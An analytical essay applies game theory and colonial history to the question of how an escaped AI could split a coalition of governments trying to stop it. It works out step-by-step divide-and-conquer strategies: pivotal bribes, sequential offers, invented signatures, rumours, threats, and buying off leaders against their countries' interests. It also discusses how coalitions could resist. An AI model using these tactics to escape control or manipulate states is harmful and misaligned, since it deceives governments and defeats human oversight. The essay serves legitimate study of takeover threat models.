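If everyone expected the list to succeed, A would expect the other four to sign, and refusing would leave it with only 10. The AI could then quietly offer A 11 instead of 101, and A would accept. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to think A has an offer it would accept whatever the others do. Without that belief, nobody further down the list has a reason to sign for less than 100.

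Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that, in general, divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when members see each other's offers, but not when the offers are private and members hold passive beliefs. Segal finds that under these beliefs a buyer never does better with private offers than with public ones. In some settings, including exclusive contracts, private offers leave the whole group better off, and he concludes that legal limits on the buyer's power to commit would help.

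Secrecy doesn't protect states that already expect each other to sign, because secret offers of 11 would still win all five. But an AI relying on the list would have to show A's offer to every state below A. It could keep E's offer secret, because the other states would sign without knowing what E was offered. A's government might agree to deal with an escaped AI only in secret, though, and a secret signature wouldn't persuade B.

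### The pivotal bribe

Some coalitions vote on whether to act. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó found in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that bribing the voters may cost an outsider almost nothing. A key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

Dal Bó's 2004 version of *Bribing Voters* explains the method with the example of a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price. The sale goes through if at least two vote yes, and it would cost each neighbour the same amount, say 100 dollars. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus another 100 dollars if that vote is decisive.

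| The other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | No loss | A penny gained |
| One yes, one no | No loss | 100 dollars lost, 100 dollars and a penny paid |
| Both yes | 100 dollars lost | 100 dollars lost, a penny paid |

Voting yes is better by a penny in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, because the sale would still pass 2 to 1 if any one of them voted no. The developer keeps every promise and pays three cents in total, while the neighbours lose 300 dollars.

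The method works for a committee of any size unless the buyer needs every vote. If the sale required all three neighbours to agree, each yes would be decisive and the developer would owe 300 dollars. Requiring unanimous consent to act against an AI doesn't protect a coalition in this way, because the AI then needs only one veto. In a coalition of five, it could promise each member a small gift for vetoing, and full compensation if that member's veto was the only one. All five would veto, and the AI would owe only the gifts. A coalition is protected if any single member can authorise the action, because the AI would then have to persuade all of them to hold back.

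A similar promise would let the AI buy the five states for less. The AI could promise each signatory 1 more than it would have got by refusing, given how many others have signed. The payment would be 101 to a state that signs alone, 81 each to two signatories, 61 to three, 31 to four and 11 to five. Each state gains 1 by signing whatever the others do, so all five sign and the AI pays 55, without having to pay anyone 101 or rely on the states being pessimistic. The promise also works in secret, because each state wants to sign whatever the others have been offered.

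One weakness is that each state must be able to check how many others signed. The AI would owe 101 to A if A alone signed but 11 if every state signed, so it would have a strong reason to invent signatures.

Dal Bó also shows that the bribe is no longer nearly free if voters dislike voting yes for its own sake, or if their constituents punish them for it even when the vote changes nothing, because the buyer would have to pay every voter for that. This is one reason public voting may protect a legislature. Where voters care mainly about the result, a secret ballot may be better because the buyer can't tell whose vote was decisive. The first version of Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2000) finds that binding agreements between voters weaken the buyer, but ordinary promises do not, because each voter would still gain by breaking them.

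Some evidence suggests that political influence can be very cheap, but it isn't evidence for this particular method. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. He offers the pivotal bribe, a payment promised for a decisive vote, as one possible explanation. There are others, and a lobbyist who put such promises in writing would take a considerable legal risk.

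### Exclusive contracts in the laboratory

Landeo and Spier (2009), in a paper also called *Naked Exclusion*, tested some of this theory with people making the decisions. They recreated the market that Rasmusen and colleagues and then Segal and Whinston had described. A seller offers buyers exclusive contracts, and a rival cannot enter profitably if enough buyers sign. Landeo and Spier varied whether the buyers could talk before deciding and whether the seller could offer them different terms.

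When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely. The working-paper version of Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* compares this to a stag hunt in which the seller sets the payoffs. The conversations were not binding, so they could help only by making buyers more confident that the others would refuse.

When buyers could communicate, exclusion became more likely if the seller could discriminate between them. The theory predicts this, because a buyer with a good enough offer should sign even if it believes everything the other buyers say.

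Landeo and Spier also found that when buyers could communicate, sellers made more generous offers if the terms had to be equal, and divide-and-conquer offers if the terms could differ. A hotline between governments might therefore force an AI to offer everyone more, or lead it to make one government an excellent offer and the rest poor ones. An equal-terms rule would prevent the second response, if anyone could enforce it. The experiment supports the direction of these effects, but doesn't show how much a government would demand to sign.

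### Which assumptions an AI would meet

The exclusive-contract models assume that contracts bind both sides. An escaped AI has no court to enforce its promises, and a signatory could take the money and rejoin the coalition. Pivotal bribes make the problem worse, because the large payment almost never falls due, so the buyer rarely gets to prove that it would pay. Dal Bó suggests that a long-lived company might earn a reputation by dealing with successive legislatures over decades, but an AI that escaped last month would have no such record.

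The AI must also have, or appear to have, a large enough budget. To make the promise that wins five states for 55, it must seem able to pay about 183, the amount it would owe if exactly three signed. Dal Bó notes that a buyer may spend less if voters think it is richer than it is. An AI that people already believed was immensely capable might benefit from this even if it had very little to give.

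Shulman's AI would offer mainly technology, which it can easily copy for many members. But some of that technology loses value when others get it too. If A accepts 101 as a military lead over B, and B then gets the same weapons, A no longer has a lead. Segal gives a commercial example in which a manufacturer sells parts secretly to two competing firms. In units chosen for easy arithmetic, each firm would earn 125 from its parts if both bought moderate amounts. Once the first has bought, the manufacturer and the second firm gain by agreeing on a larger order, which raises the second firm's earnings to about 141 and cuts the first's to about 94. The first firm can foresee this, so it will pay less. Similarly, a government that expected the AI to arm its rival next would want more than 101, or a promise that the AI would never deal with the rival.

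In the models, the buyer knows what each member's freedom is worth to that member. Suppose that A would in fact get 120 by staying free while the others do, perhaps because its leaders value independence more than the AI had guessed. A might then refuse 101. B, C, D and E all based their decisions on A signing, so all five deals can fail. If the AI misjudged only E, it would lose only E. To guard against such mistakes, the AI could add 20 to every offer and still pay only about 380 for freedom that was worth at least 500 to the members.

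The states' confidence in one another's reasoning also matters. If B fears that C, D and E will refuse, it should accept 81 only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that A will sign. With an offer of 91, that threshold falls to 45 per cent. Stolen intelligence might help the AI set these prices, and it could tolerate mistakes near the bottom of the list. The first few states would be harder, because one stubborn government among them could leave all the others with no reason to sign. The AI could reduce that risk by waiting for A to sign before making B an offer.

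## How a coalition breaks up when offers come one after another

An AI that waits for each state's answer before making its next offer can pay less, because it can credibly threaten to sign deals with the others and isolate any state that refuses.

Segal and Whinston's work on exclusive contracts covers sequential offers, and the lecture slides *exclusive dealing* (2015) give a simple numerical example. A monopolist sells to three buyers. A rival needs at least two of them to break even, so two exclusive contracts keep it out. The monopolist then earns 9 from each of the three buyers, and each buyer loses 12.

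If the monopolist approaches the buyers in turn and the first refuses, it needs both of the others to sign. It can pay them 12 each, because it would spend 24 to earn 27. The first buyer would then lose 12 despite refusing, so it may as well sign for almost nothing. Once it has signed, the monopolist needs only one more buyer. If the second refuses, the monopolist can pay the third 12, so the second also signs for almost nothing. The monopolist never has to pay anyone 12, although the buyers sign because it could.

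The seller must be willing to make these offers. If it earned only 7 from each buyer, it would not spend 24 to earn 21. The first buyer could then keep the market open by refusing, and would want a payment of 12 to sign.

### If the AI can ask each state only once

*Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) studies a general version of this bargaining, in which an unwelcome "principal" offers contracts to several agents. An agent without a contract does better when more of the others are also without one. The five states are in the same position, since their payoffs fall from 100 to 10 as the others sign. Genicot and Ray rule out coordination failure by assuming that agents who receive offers at the same time will refuse if they would all gain by refusing together. The coalition therefore cannot break up just because each agent fears that the others will accept.

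In the 2003 version of *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray first suppose that the principal cannot approach the same agent twice. There is then only one equilibrium, in which the principal begins by making good offers, on varying terms, to several agents at once. It must approach the rest one by one, and its offers to them drop abruptly to near the lowest of all the outside options.

The five-state example can show why. Suppose each signature is worth 50 to the AI, any state that refuses stays free permanently, and the talks are short compared with how long their results last. The amounts again leave out the small extra payment.

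| State | What the AI does if this state refuses | What the state then gets | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives up, with five states free | 100 | 100 |
| B | Gives up, with four states free | 80 | 80 |
| C | Signs D for 60 and E for 30 | 10 | 10 |
| D | Signs E for 30 | 10 | 10 |
| E | Has nobody left to sign | 10 | 10 |

C's position explains the drop. If C refuses after A and B have signed, D can demand 60, because if D refused too, E would also want 60 and the AI would stop. Once D has signed, only C would be left to refuse alongside E, so E would accept 30. The AI would therefore pay 90 for two signatures worth 100, and C would be the only one left unsigned, with 10. C can foresee this and accepts 10 straight away.

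B is in a much stronger position. If B refuses, the AI would have to pay 80 to C, 60 to D and 30 to E. That total of 170 is more than the 150 the signatures are worth, so the AI would give up. It therefore has to pay B the full 80. A can demand 100 for the same reason.

By making some of its offers in sequence, the AI pays 210 in total for signatures worth 250. Making all five offers at once would cost 280, so the AI would not try to break up the coalition that way.

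The AI also has to make its offers to C, D and E one at a time. If it offered each of them 10 at the same time, they would all refuse and get 60 each. When the offers come in sequence, C has to answer before D and E have offers to refuse.

An AI that values the signatures more may pay less for them. If each signature is worth 65 to the AI, it would keep making offers even after A refused, because the other four would cost it 240 and be worth 260. A would then be left alone with 10, as would any other state that refused. All five therefore sign for 10 each, or 50 in total. A coalition that overestimated what an AI stood to gain could accept too little.

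### If the AI can come back

In the other variant, the principal can approach the same agent repeatedly. There are now many equilibria, and in some of them the agents can resist for a while, but Genicot and Ray prove that they must give in after a finite time.

How long the agents can hold out depends on the *discount factor*, which is the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. At 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 90 today. As the discount factor approaches 1, the longest possible delay grows without limit. But the agents' average payoff, with later years discounted, stays below what they would get by remaining free, and the gap does not shrink to zero.

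A coalition that holds out for a century may still do badly, because a patient AI can be willing to wait that long for a cheaper deal. Suppose each signature is worth 80 a year to the AI, or 400 for all five. It could sign all five states today for 280 a year and keep 120. The least it could pay is 50 a year, which would leave it 350. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would wait up to ten years for the cheaper deal, because 350 a year starting then is worth about 122 a year starting now. At 0.99, it would wait up to 106 years.

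If each state gets 100 a year until the AI stops waiting and 10 a year afterwards, the state's discounted average is about 69 in both cases. A more patient AI will wait longer, but states that are as patient as the AI will also care more about the years after they give in.

Ray, in *Principal-Agent Relationships*, sums up the published paper by saying that agents cannot resist an "invasion" by the principal and keep their best payoff. The delay may matter more to governments facing an escaped AI than to the agents in the model, who can only enjoy being free while it lasts. Governments could use ten years, or even ten weeks, to look for the AI's servers. If they might find them, the AI has a reason to offer more for an early deal, and the states have a better reason to refuse.

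### Sequential offers in the laboratory

*Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2014) tested whether a seller can break up a group of buyers more easily by approaching them in turn. It found that the seller can, but has to pay them much more than the theory predicts.

The 2011 version of *Naked exclusion in the lab* describes an experiment in which 198 students in Copenhagen played as sellers and buyers for 20 rounds, with two buyers to each seller. If both buyers refused an exclusive contract, they earned 500 points each and the seller earned 50. If at least one signed, both buyers earned 165 plus whatever the seller had paid them, and the seller earned 500 minus its payments. A rational buyer should therefore accept any offer above 335, whatever the other does. If the seller approaches the buyers in turn, the first should accept an offer of 0 or 1 point, because the seller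 can always get the second to sign.

| How the seller made its offers | How often a buyer signed | Average payment when one did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal terms, both at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different terms allowed, both at once | 59% | 254 |
| In turn, second buyer sees the first offer | 81% | 248 |
| In turn, first offer hidden | 74% | 261 |

Being free to offer different terms made no significant difference when sellers made both offers at once, but approaching the buyers in turn did. Sellers who made both offers at once earned 119 on average when they used the textbook method of paying one buyer well and the other badly, and 183 when they made other pairs of offers.

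The price was high because first buyers rejected low offers. When the second buyer could see the first offer, first buyers accepted no offers of 35 or less and 63 per cent of offers between 136 and 235. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other often rejects a small share, even though both then get nothing. Sellers seem to have expected such rejections, since their first offers averaged about 182. Once the first buyer had signed, sellers offered the second about 6.

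Some second buyers were stubborn too. After a first buyer refused, most sellers offered the second more than 335, and second buyers still refused a quarter of those offers. They would have earned more by accepting, since nobody else could sign. The theory relies on the first buyer believing that the second will never refuse such an offer. If governments are as stubborn as these students, C might turn down 10 in the hope that D or E would turn down far more.

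The cost of excluding the rival fell over the 20 rounds when buyers could see the first offer, so experience may bring people closer to the theory. It may also have the opposite effect. In an earlier set of sessions, everyone first played the version with equal terms, and approaching buyers in turn then helped the seller only if the first buyer's terms were secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that the buyers had got used to good results and expected them to continue. A coalition that has already held together through one round of offers might therefore be harder to split in the next.

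### The rush to be early and the power of being last

In the five-state example, each signature is worth 50, but the AI pays B 80 for signing and C only 10. A state that expects the coalition to fail should therefore try to sign before the others.

An AI could exploit each state's doubt about whether the others will refuse. Suppose state A has signed for 100, and the AI announces that it will pay 45 to whichever of the other four signs first and 10 to each of the rest. If all four refuse, they keep 80 each. A state that can sign at once should do so if it thinks another is more than 50 per cent likely to take the 45. If all four sign, the AI pays 175 for the whole coalition instead of 210. This offer would fail against Genicot and Ray's agents, who would all refuse together. Real governments have less reason to be confident that the others will refuse, and the government whose parliament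 takes longest to approve a treaty is in the worst position because it is least able to sign first.

If the AI needs several things that are useless unless it has them all, a seller gets more by signing late. Suppose the AI needs chips from one firm, electricity from another and a site from a third. All three are worth 400 to it, and any two without the third are worth nothing. Suppose also that the firms lose nothing by selling, and the AI and each firm split the gain from their deal equally.

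The AI can't recover what it has already paid the other firms, so the last firm to sell bargains over the full 400 and gets 200. The second-to-last firm expects this, so it bargains over the 200 that the AI will have left and gets 100. The firm that sells first gets only 50, which leaves the AI with 50. Each firm wants the others to sell first, so they may all wait.

The last holder gets this much only if it can haggle and is hard to replace. If the AI could make one final offer and walk away, as in Genicot and Ray's model, the holder would settle for almost nothing.

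An AI could reduce the bill by starting with the firm it cannot replace. Suppose only the chips are unique, and the site and the electricity cost 30 each from any of several sellers. If the AI buys those first, the chip firm bargains over 400 and gets 200. If the AI goes to the chip firm first, they split only the 340 left after those costs, and the chip firm gets 170.

The same state could be in either position, depending on what it offers the AI. If the AI mainly wants to weaken a joint effort against it, each state that signs lets the AI offer less to the rest, so states that sign late do badly. But if any one of three great powers could destroy the AI's only datacentre by itself, promises of restraint from two of them would be nearly worthless without the third's. The third could ask for almost anything, unless the AI could move its servers first.

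### What changes when the assumptions change

An AI that is short of time can't always wait for answers. If each signature is worth 50 to it, all five are worth 250, but buying them in one round of offers would take 280, so it would give up. With two rounds, it could offer 100 to A, 80 to B and 10 to C, and then 30 to D and 10 to E, for a total of 230, which makes the break-up profitable. In the short period that Gruetzemacher describes after an escape, when the authorities can still find the AI's computers, a coalition that takes a long time to answer might leave it no time for a second round.

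If states can bind themselves to refuse, even a partial pact may save the whole coalition. Suppose C, D and E make a binding promise to sign together or not at all. After A and B have signed, the three can get 60 each by refusing, so the AI would have to pay them 180 for signatures worth 150. Without those three, it would be paying A and B 180 for signatures worth 100, so it would not sign up A and B in the first place, and they stay free too, although they have promised nothing.

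Binding agreements do not always lead to a good result for the whole group, though. Ray summarises a 2007 paper he wrote with Kyle Hyndman, in which agreements are permanent unless every signatory agrees to change them. In some four-player games, the outcome is inefficient from every starting point if the players respond only to the current situation and ignore how they got there. A permanent pact may protect a coalition at first but keep it in a bad arrangement later.

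If states can leave their deals with the AI, the cheapest deals become the least stable. C, D and E could cancel their contracts together and get 60 each instead of 10. To prevent this, the AI would have to pay them 60, 30 and 10, which would bring its total back to 280 and erase everything it had saved by making offers in sequence.

*Contractual Chains*, by Watson, also suggests that the right to cancel can help a group. Watson studies people whose actions affect each other but who cannot all contract with one another directly. He finds that they can get arbitrarily close to the best total result if a chain of contracts connects them and the rules allow contracts to form or end in sequence. His solution uses penalties for cancelling and *assurance contracts*, which generally take effect only if others agree too. This assumes that someone enforces the contracts.

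Cancelling a deal also helps only if it restores what the state gave up. If the AI has already used C's electricity to build a robot factory or find the submarines of C's neighbours, the three states might get only 5 each after cancelling, and they would do better to keep their deals. An AI worried about cancellation would therefore want the most damaging part of each deal delivered first.

Not knowing who has signed can help either side. In a laboratory experiment, Boone and colleagues hid the first buyer's terms from some second buyers but always told them whether the first had signed, so the experiment can't show what happens when states don't know who has signed.

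Suppose C knows that A has signed but doubts whether B has. C gets 10 by refusing if B has signed and 80 if B has not. With a 10 per cent chance that B has not signed, C should want at least 17 to sign, and with a 50 per cent chance it should want at least 45. An AI that had signed B would therefore have good reason to prove it, because C should then be willing to sign for as little as 10.

An AI that had no deals yet could tell each of the five states that two others had already signed. If all five believed this, the AI could get each of them to sign for 10. C could call A and B to check, but a government that had signed in secret would also say it hadn't.

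## Whether a signatory could trust the AI to keep its side

The prices worked out so far assume that the AI pays what it promised. Once it has what it wants, it may have no reason to. An argument against ever signing starts from there and has four premises:

1. The AI pays a signatory only while it needs something from it, such as electricity, land or restraint.
2. The deal itself ends that need. The electricity runs factories that build the AI's own power stations, and a few months of restraint give it time to copy itself elsewhere.
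3. Once the need has ended, nothing else makes the AI pay.
4. The signatory can foresee all of this before it signs.

Whether a state should sign depends on what it gets if it refuses as well as what it gets if it signs. Many local allies of colonial conquerors signed because refusing looked worse. The argument that no prudent state would sign has premises only about what a state gets if it signs. If its conclusion is right, divide and rule fails at the first offer and the coalition needs no other protection.

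### Bargains that change who is stronger

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that divide a territory again each year. One state demands a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state held the year before, the more likely it is to win a war, so every concession weakens the state that makes it, and the state that gains cannot commit itself to demanding no more.

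Fearon found that the state losing territory never fights, provided that a small transfer of territory changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Suppose two states start with half the territory each, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost the second state as much as the whole territory yields in a year. The first state then takes 1 per cent of the territory every year, and after 50 years the second state has disappeared without a fight. The second state foresaw this from the start, but fighting would not have left it better off in any of those years.

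Foresight makes the victim more stubborn. If territory had no effect on strength, the first state would have taken 10 per cent in the first year and then stopped. The outcome depends on how much strength each gain in territory brings. If the odds were half as sensitive to territory, the two states would settle permanently at 70 and 30 per cent. If the odds were more sensitive than in the first example, a state that began with clearly less territory would lose all or nearly all of it.

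Bargaining can break down when a single concession would sharply raise the enemy's chance of winning a war, as giving up the only defensible river crossing might. A state may then prefer to fight while it still can. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces preventive wars, first strikes and conflicts over strategic territory to the same cause, a shift in power so large and fast that it outweighs the gains from peace. Powell also shows that small shifts are less dangerous than Fearon's model implies. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a concession has to raise the enemy's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points before war is certain.

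Goldstein gives reasons to expect jumps of this kind from AI. Models sometimes acquire abilities suddenly as developers train them on more data with more computing power, and AIs that improve other AIs could speed this up. He also points out that some possible bargains are about power itself. If a state asked for an off-switch as a guarantee, agreeing would weaken the AI, so the AI has most reason to refuse the guarantee that a signatory would most want.

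He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow. An escaped AI could offer such a limit as part of a deal, much as a state might give up a weapons programme to show that it will not attack later. The signatory would then need to know about all the computers the AI was using, including those in countries that had made separate deals with it.

### How much trust is enough

Suppose the AI offers one of the five states 120. The state gets 120 if the AI keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, the same as the last free state gets. Refusing is worth 100 if all the others refuse too. In that case, the state should sign only if it thinks the AI is more than 82 per cent likely to keep its word, and few governments would be that sure of an escaped AI.

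| Others expected to sign | Value of refusing | Chance of being paid that makes signing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Over 82% |
| One | 80 | Over 64% |
| Two | 60 | Over 45% |
| Three | 30 | Over 18% |
| Four | 10 | Any chance at all |

The AI is no more honest in the last row than in the first, but fear of the other members makes a doubtful promise acceptable. An AI with a poor reputation could therefore gain more by spreading rumours about who is about to sign than by improving its reputation.

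The table may overstate how much a state needs to trust the AI before signing, because it assumes that a state that refuses is safe from the AI. An AI strong enough to cheat its signatories might also be strong enough to plunder the states that refused. Suppose two other states have signed. If the AI is honest, a state gets 120 by signing and 60 by refusing. If the AI is dishonest, suppose it reduces every state to 10, whether or not that state signed. The state should then sign however little it trusts the AI, unless it is certain the AI is dishonest.

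That reasoning fails for a *pivotal member*, one whose acceptance decides whether the coalition can still stop the AI. If refusing would keep the AI too weak to plunder anyone, a member that accepts gives up a secure payoff, and the argument from broken promises applies fully. A leader who believes his country is pivotal should therefore demand very strong evidence of the AI's honesty. A leader who thinks the coalition can no longer stop the AI has no reason to demand it, but he may be wrong about the coalition.

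### Payment in advance

The AI could avoid the question of trust by delivering its side of the deal first, provided that what it delivered would still be useful after the AI had grown strong. A better way of making steel would probably keep its value, but weapons that run on software the AI wrote might not.

If the AI pays first, it also has to trust the state, which could take the money and tell the coalition where the servers are. The usual solution is to trade in instalments. If a state sells electricity month by month, neither side risks more than a month's worth until the AI no longer needs the next delivery. The state would want a large payment just before then, but the AI is likely to know better than the state when that will be.

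According to Powell, a side that will be stronger later can credibly offer at most everything there is to divide today, plus whatever it will be unable to take by force later. Suppose an AI and a state divide 100 a year, again with a discount factor of 0.9, so that the whole future is worth 1,000. If the AI will be able to secure 95 per cent for itself from next year on, its best credible offer is worth 145, with 100 now and 45 later. A state that could secure 600 by joining an attack on the AI today should reject that offer. If its partners have already signed and it could secure only 100 by itself, it should accept.

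In the earlier example with sequential offers, the AI needs very little trust from most of the states. C, D and E sign for 10 each, which is no more than they would have after a betrayal, so they lose nothing if the AI cheats them. Only A and B, which sign for 100 and 80, have much to lose, and the AI could pay them in advance.

C can still be protected if D and E distrust the AI. C accepts 10 only because the AI could otherwise sign D for 60 and E for 30, and both would have to believe that it would pay. If they thought the chance of payment was 80 per cent, D would want a promise of 72.5 and E a promise of 35. The total of 107.5 is more than the 100 that their signatures are worth, so an AI that meant to pay would give up, and C could refuse safely. An AI that meant to cheat could promise them any amount, so D and E have reason to become more suspicious as the offers improve.

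### Generosity that costs the AI little

Another objection is that the AI might keep its promise because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people need only 1 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cared even slightly about its early helpers might leave them that much.

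Mohseni doubts that slight concern for people would be enough. He assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people. The AI's concern for people would then have to approach perfect alignment to leave them as well off as before. An AI whose desire for resources levelled off could be generous with much less concern, but nobody knows which kind an escaped AI would be. Mohseni also cites Barnett's counterargument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI could still want a country's land without wanting to harm the country.

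The AI's generosity, even if real, is a weak reason to sign. An AI kind enough to leave people 1 per cent has no obvious reason to exclude those whose governments refused the deal. A signatory needs the AI to be loyal to it in particular, and an AI that breaks promises to its developers has not shown much loyalty.

A signatory could rely instead on its ability to hurt the AI. In Mohseni's model, with the same figures, even an AI that needed nothing from people and cared nothing for them would accept terms that left people as well off as before, if people could destroy more than 1 per cent of its full output. A state that hosts the AI's servers has some ability to do this, because it can bomb them. Goldstein describes a similar idea, adapted from a 1955 proposal by Szilard, in which people publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. The threat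 weakens as the AI copies itself to other countries.

### The AI's reputation with states that are still free

If the AI cheats A, then B, C, D and E may refuse to deal with it, so it has a reason to pay A for as long as it wants their signatures. In the example with sequential offers, each signature is worth 50 to the AI. After A has signed, the other four signatures are worth 200 to the AI and it would pay 110 for them, so its reputation is worth 90. But it owes A 100, so if it could keep that money and lose only the other four deals, cheating would leave it 10 better off.

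A could deal with this by demanding half the money in advance. The AI would then owe A only 50 and would stand to lose 90 by defaulting. But this protection weakens as more states sign. When only E is left, the AI expects to gain 40 from E's signature, which is less than the 50 it still owes A. After E signs, the AI has no more signatures to lose by defaulting.

People can usually trust shops partly because a shop always expects more customers, but the AI would eventually have no more states to win over. An AI that planned to betray every signatory at that point would still have good reason to keep its promises until then, so a spotless record would be weak evidence of what it will do once the coalition has gone. A state that signs in secret gives up even this temporary protection, because the states that have not signed cannot see whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

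### Promises that a state could inspect

Some people expect AIs to make more credible promises than states can. A state's next government can break a treaty, and no higher authority can punish it for doing so. An AI is a computer program, so in principle its partners could examine it before trusting it. They might hold its weights jointly, or train a new AI together and give it weapons and fixed rules for enforcing the agreement. The inspection would not have to be perfect, since the parties only need to think the deal is better than their alternatives.

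Examining a model's weights is not enough to predict how it will behave, and one party could sabotage an AI that several parties train together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) distinguishes simple software agents, which can show each other their source code, from agents built on large language models, which might instead commit themselves to certain values. The paper leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming such values.

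Governments that sincerely want others to trust their AI face the same difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries if its AI systems became powerful enough to let it trample them. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that describes how a model should behave. But training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and countries still lack the technical means to prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. The paper also says that a country able to bind itself might come under pressure to make particular commitments. An escaped AI might likewise press such a state to promise never to rejoin the coalition.

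A similar worry applies to middle powers that ally with a great power that looks likely to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This strategy succeeds only if the great power wins the race, keeps control of what it builds and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the weaker ally could do nothing if the great power broke its word. A state that signs with an escaped AI would eventually be in the same position, and no voters or courts would restrain the AI.

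Inspection is even harder when the AI has escaped. The AI might let a government examine one copy while others ran elsewhere, and the government could not tell whether the copies were identical. The government would probably need other AI systems to do the examining, and a reason to trust those too. Inspection tools supplied by the AI itself would provide very little assurance.

An honest AI might also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies this problem in AI assistants that make promises to their users. It defines a commitment as an action that one party owes another once a condition holds, within a set time, unless something releases the first party from the obligation. A government could insist on promises in that form, replacing "we will protect you" with a promise to restore the electricity supply within two days of a cyberattack. The government would then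 at least know when the AI had broken its word. But the AI would be unable to keep even a sincere promise if it lost its servers or its developers regained control of it.

### Threats that make refusal worse

An AI could also make its offer more attractive by threatening any state that refuses. Suppose an attack would reduce a state from 100 to 40. Accepting the offer of 120 is then worthwhile if there is at least a 27 per cent chance that the AI will keep its word, compared with 82 per cent without the threat. The AI might need to offer only safety. If obedience leaves the state with 100 when the AI keeps its word and 10 when it does not, a 33 per cent chance is enough.

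But a threat also depends on trust. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a coercer has to convince its target both that it will punish refusal and that it will hold back if the target gives in. A state that expects the AI to attack it anyway gains nothing by obeying. An AI with no credibility would therefore be bad at both extortion and bribery, although one that people believed a third of the time could do quite well in this example.

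Powerful states often fail to get their way by threats. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of threats that demand a change at 35 per cent, and describes such demands as harder to achieve than deterrence, which aims to keep things as they are. By that reasoning, an AI would find it easier to deter governments from interfering with its existing servers than to obtain new ones by threats.

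*Goliath's Curse* offers an explanation for the failures. A weak state that gives in once may get a reputation for giving in, so it can be sensible to resist even a much stronger opponent. The opponent could compensate by demanding less or adding a payment, but its strength makes it more likely to misjudge how much is needed. An escaped AI might make the same mistake. It would have an advantage over most coercers if it could convince its target that this demand was the last, but that is the kind of promise Fearon's stronger state cannot make.

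### Leaders who gain while their country loses

The argument from broken promises treats a state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows why a ruling faction might choose a war that is bad for its country if fighting improves its chance of staying in power. By the same reasoning, a faction might sign with an AI to stay in power, even if the deal is bad for its country.

Suppose that whoever governs gets 80 per cent of what the country has, and the opposition gets 20 per cent. If the president refuses the AI's offer, the country has 100 units and he has an even chance of keeping office, so he can expect 50. If he signs, the country will have only 70 on average, because the AI may well cheat it, but the AI's help gives him a 90 per cent chance of staying in office. He can then expect about 52, so he signs, even though the country loses 30 on average.

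Both factions could do better if the opposition made a binding promise to give the president a larger share after he lost office, but in Powell's model it can't. A country that already treats its former leaders and their supporters well has less to fear. Even there, if the faction out of power got 40 per cent, the president could still expect 50 per cent by refusing but only about 41 per cent by signing.

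The president also has to trust the AI, and an AI that can keep him in office can probably remove him. But he may need its help only until the next election, and it may need him for at least that long. Its promise can therefore be believable for two years, even if nobody should believe it for twenty.

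## Colonial conquest through local allies

Local rulers in the colonial period often had to decide how far to trust a foreign power that was growing stronger. Historians know how those decisions turned out, so they offer some evidence about the promises an escaped AI might make. In Mexico, India and North America, the newcomers made deals with some local states while fighting or dispossessing others, and eventually ruled almost all of them. These cases are only analogies, because the newcomers were human and answered to kings, shareholders or voters.

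### Cortés and Tlaxcala

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, often called the Aztecs, took tribute from much of central Mexico. Tlaxcala, a confederation of four city-states to the east, had never submitted to them. Hostile territory surrounded it, and for some sixty years the Mexica had kept salt, cotton and other goods from reaching it.

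The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in early September 1519 and then joined them. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), they brought tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and of how local armies fought, food, and a safe place to retreat. Their expectations came from local custom, under which a victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the losers and left their rulers, religion and economy alone. Spain meant to govern its conquests directly, and Carballo thinks this difference explains why the allies expected a better outcome than they got.

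Estimates of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 run from about 900 to 1,400 Spaniards and from 50,000 to 200,000 local allies. Spaniards therefore made up at most 3 per cent of it, and perhaps less than half a per cent. The historian Federico Navarrete (2021), in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, doubts that Cortés really commanded this army. The allies agreed on almost nothing except beating the Mexica, and each had its own war aim. Chalco wanted to undo a conquest fifty years old, Huejotzingo wanted to undo a more recent one, and Texcoco was turning on its old partners to gain power, as it had before.

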